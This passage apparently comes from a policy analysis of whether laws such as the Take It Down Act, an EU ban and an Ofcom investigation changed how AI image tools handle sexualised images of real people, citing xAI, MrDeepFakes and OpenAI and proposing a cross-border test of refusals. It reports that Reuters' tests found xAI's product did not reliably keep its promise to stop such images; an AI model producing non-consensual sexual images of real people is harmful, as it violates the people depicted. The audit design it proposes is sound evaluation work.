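The clearest evidence comes from xAI, which promised in January to stop generating bikini pictures of real people, but only in places where such pictures are illegal. Reuters' tests later that month showed that the product did not reliably match the promise. X also fixed its age checks during Ofcom's investigation, which protected children from seeing pornography but did not help the people depicted in it.

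MrDeepFakes closed in May 2025, about a week after Congress passed the Take It Down Act. A supplier had abandoned the site, possibly because it was worried about the new law, but the site's operators did not give that as the reason.

OpenAI's rate of unsafe sexual images was lower in September 2026, after the EU had adopted its ban but before the ban took effect. The drop was not statistically significant. OpenAI may have been preparing for the deadline, but it had been working on filters for such images since 2022.

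The ban itself could hardly have produced measurable results in its first days. A fair test would be to send the same requests for nude edits, using photographs of consenting adults, from inside and outside the EU. If a provider refused them only inside the EU, the ban would be the likely reason. If it refused them everywhere, the ban might still be responsible, because one strict filter can be cheaper to run than two. That filter would also protect women in countries without such a law.
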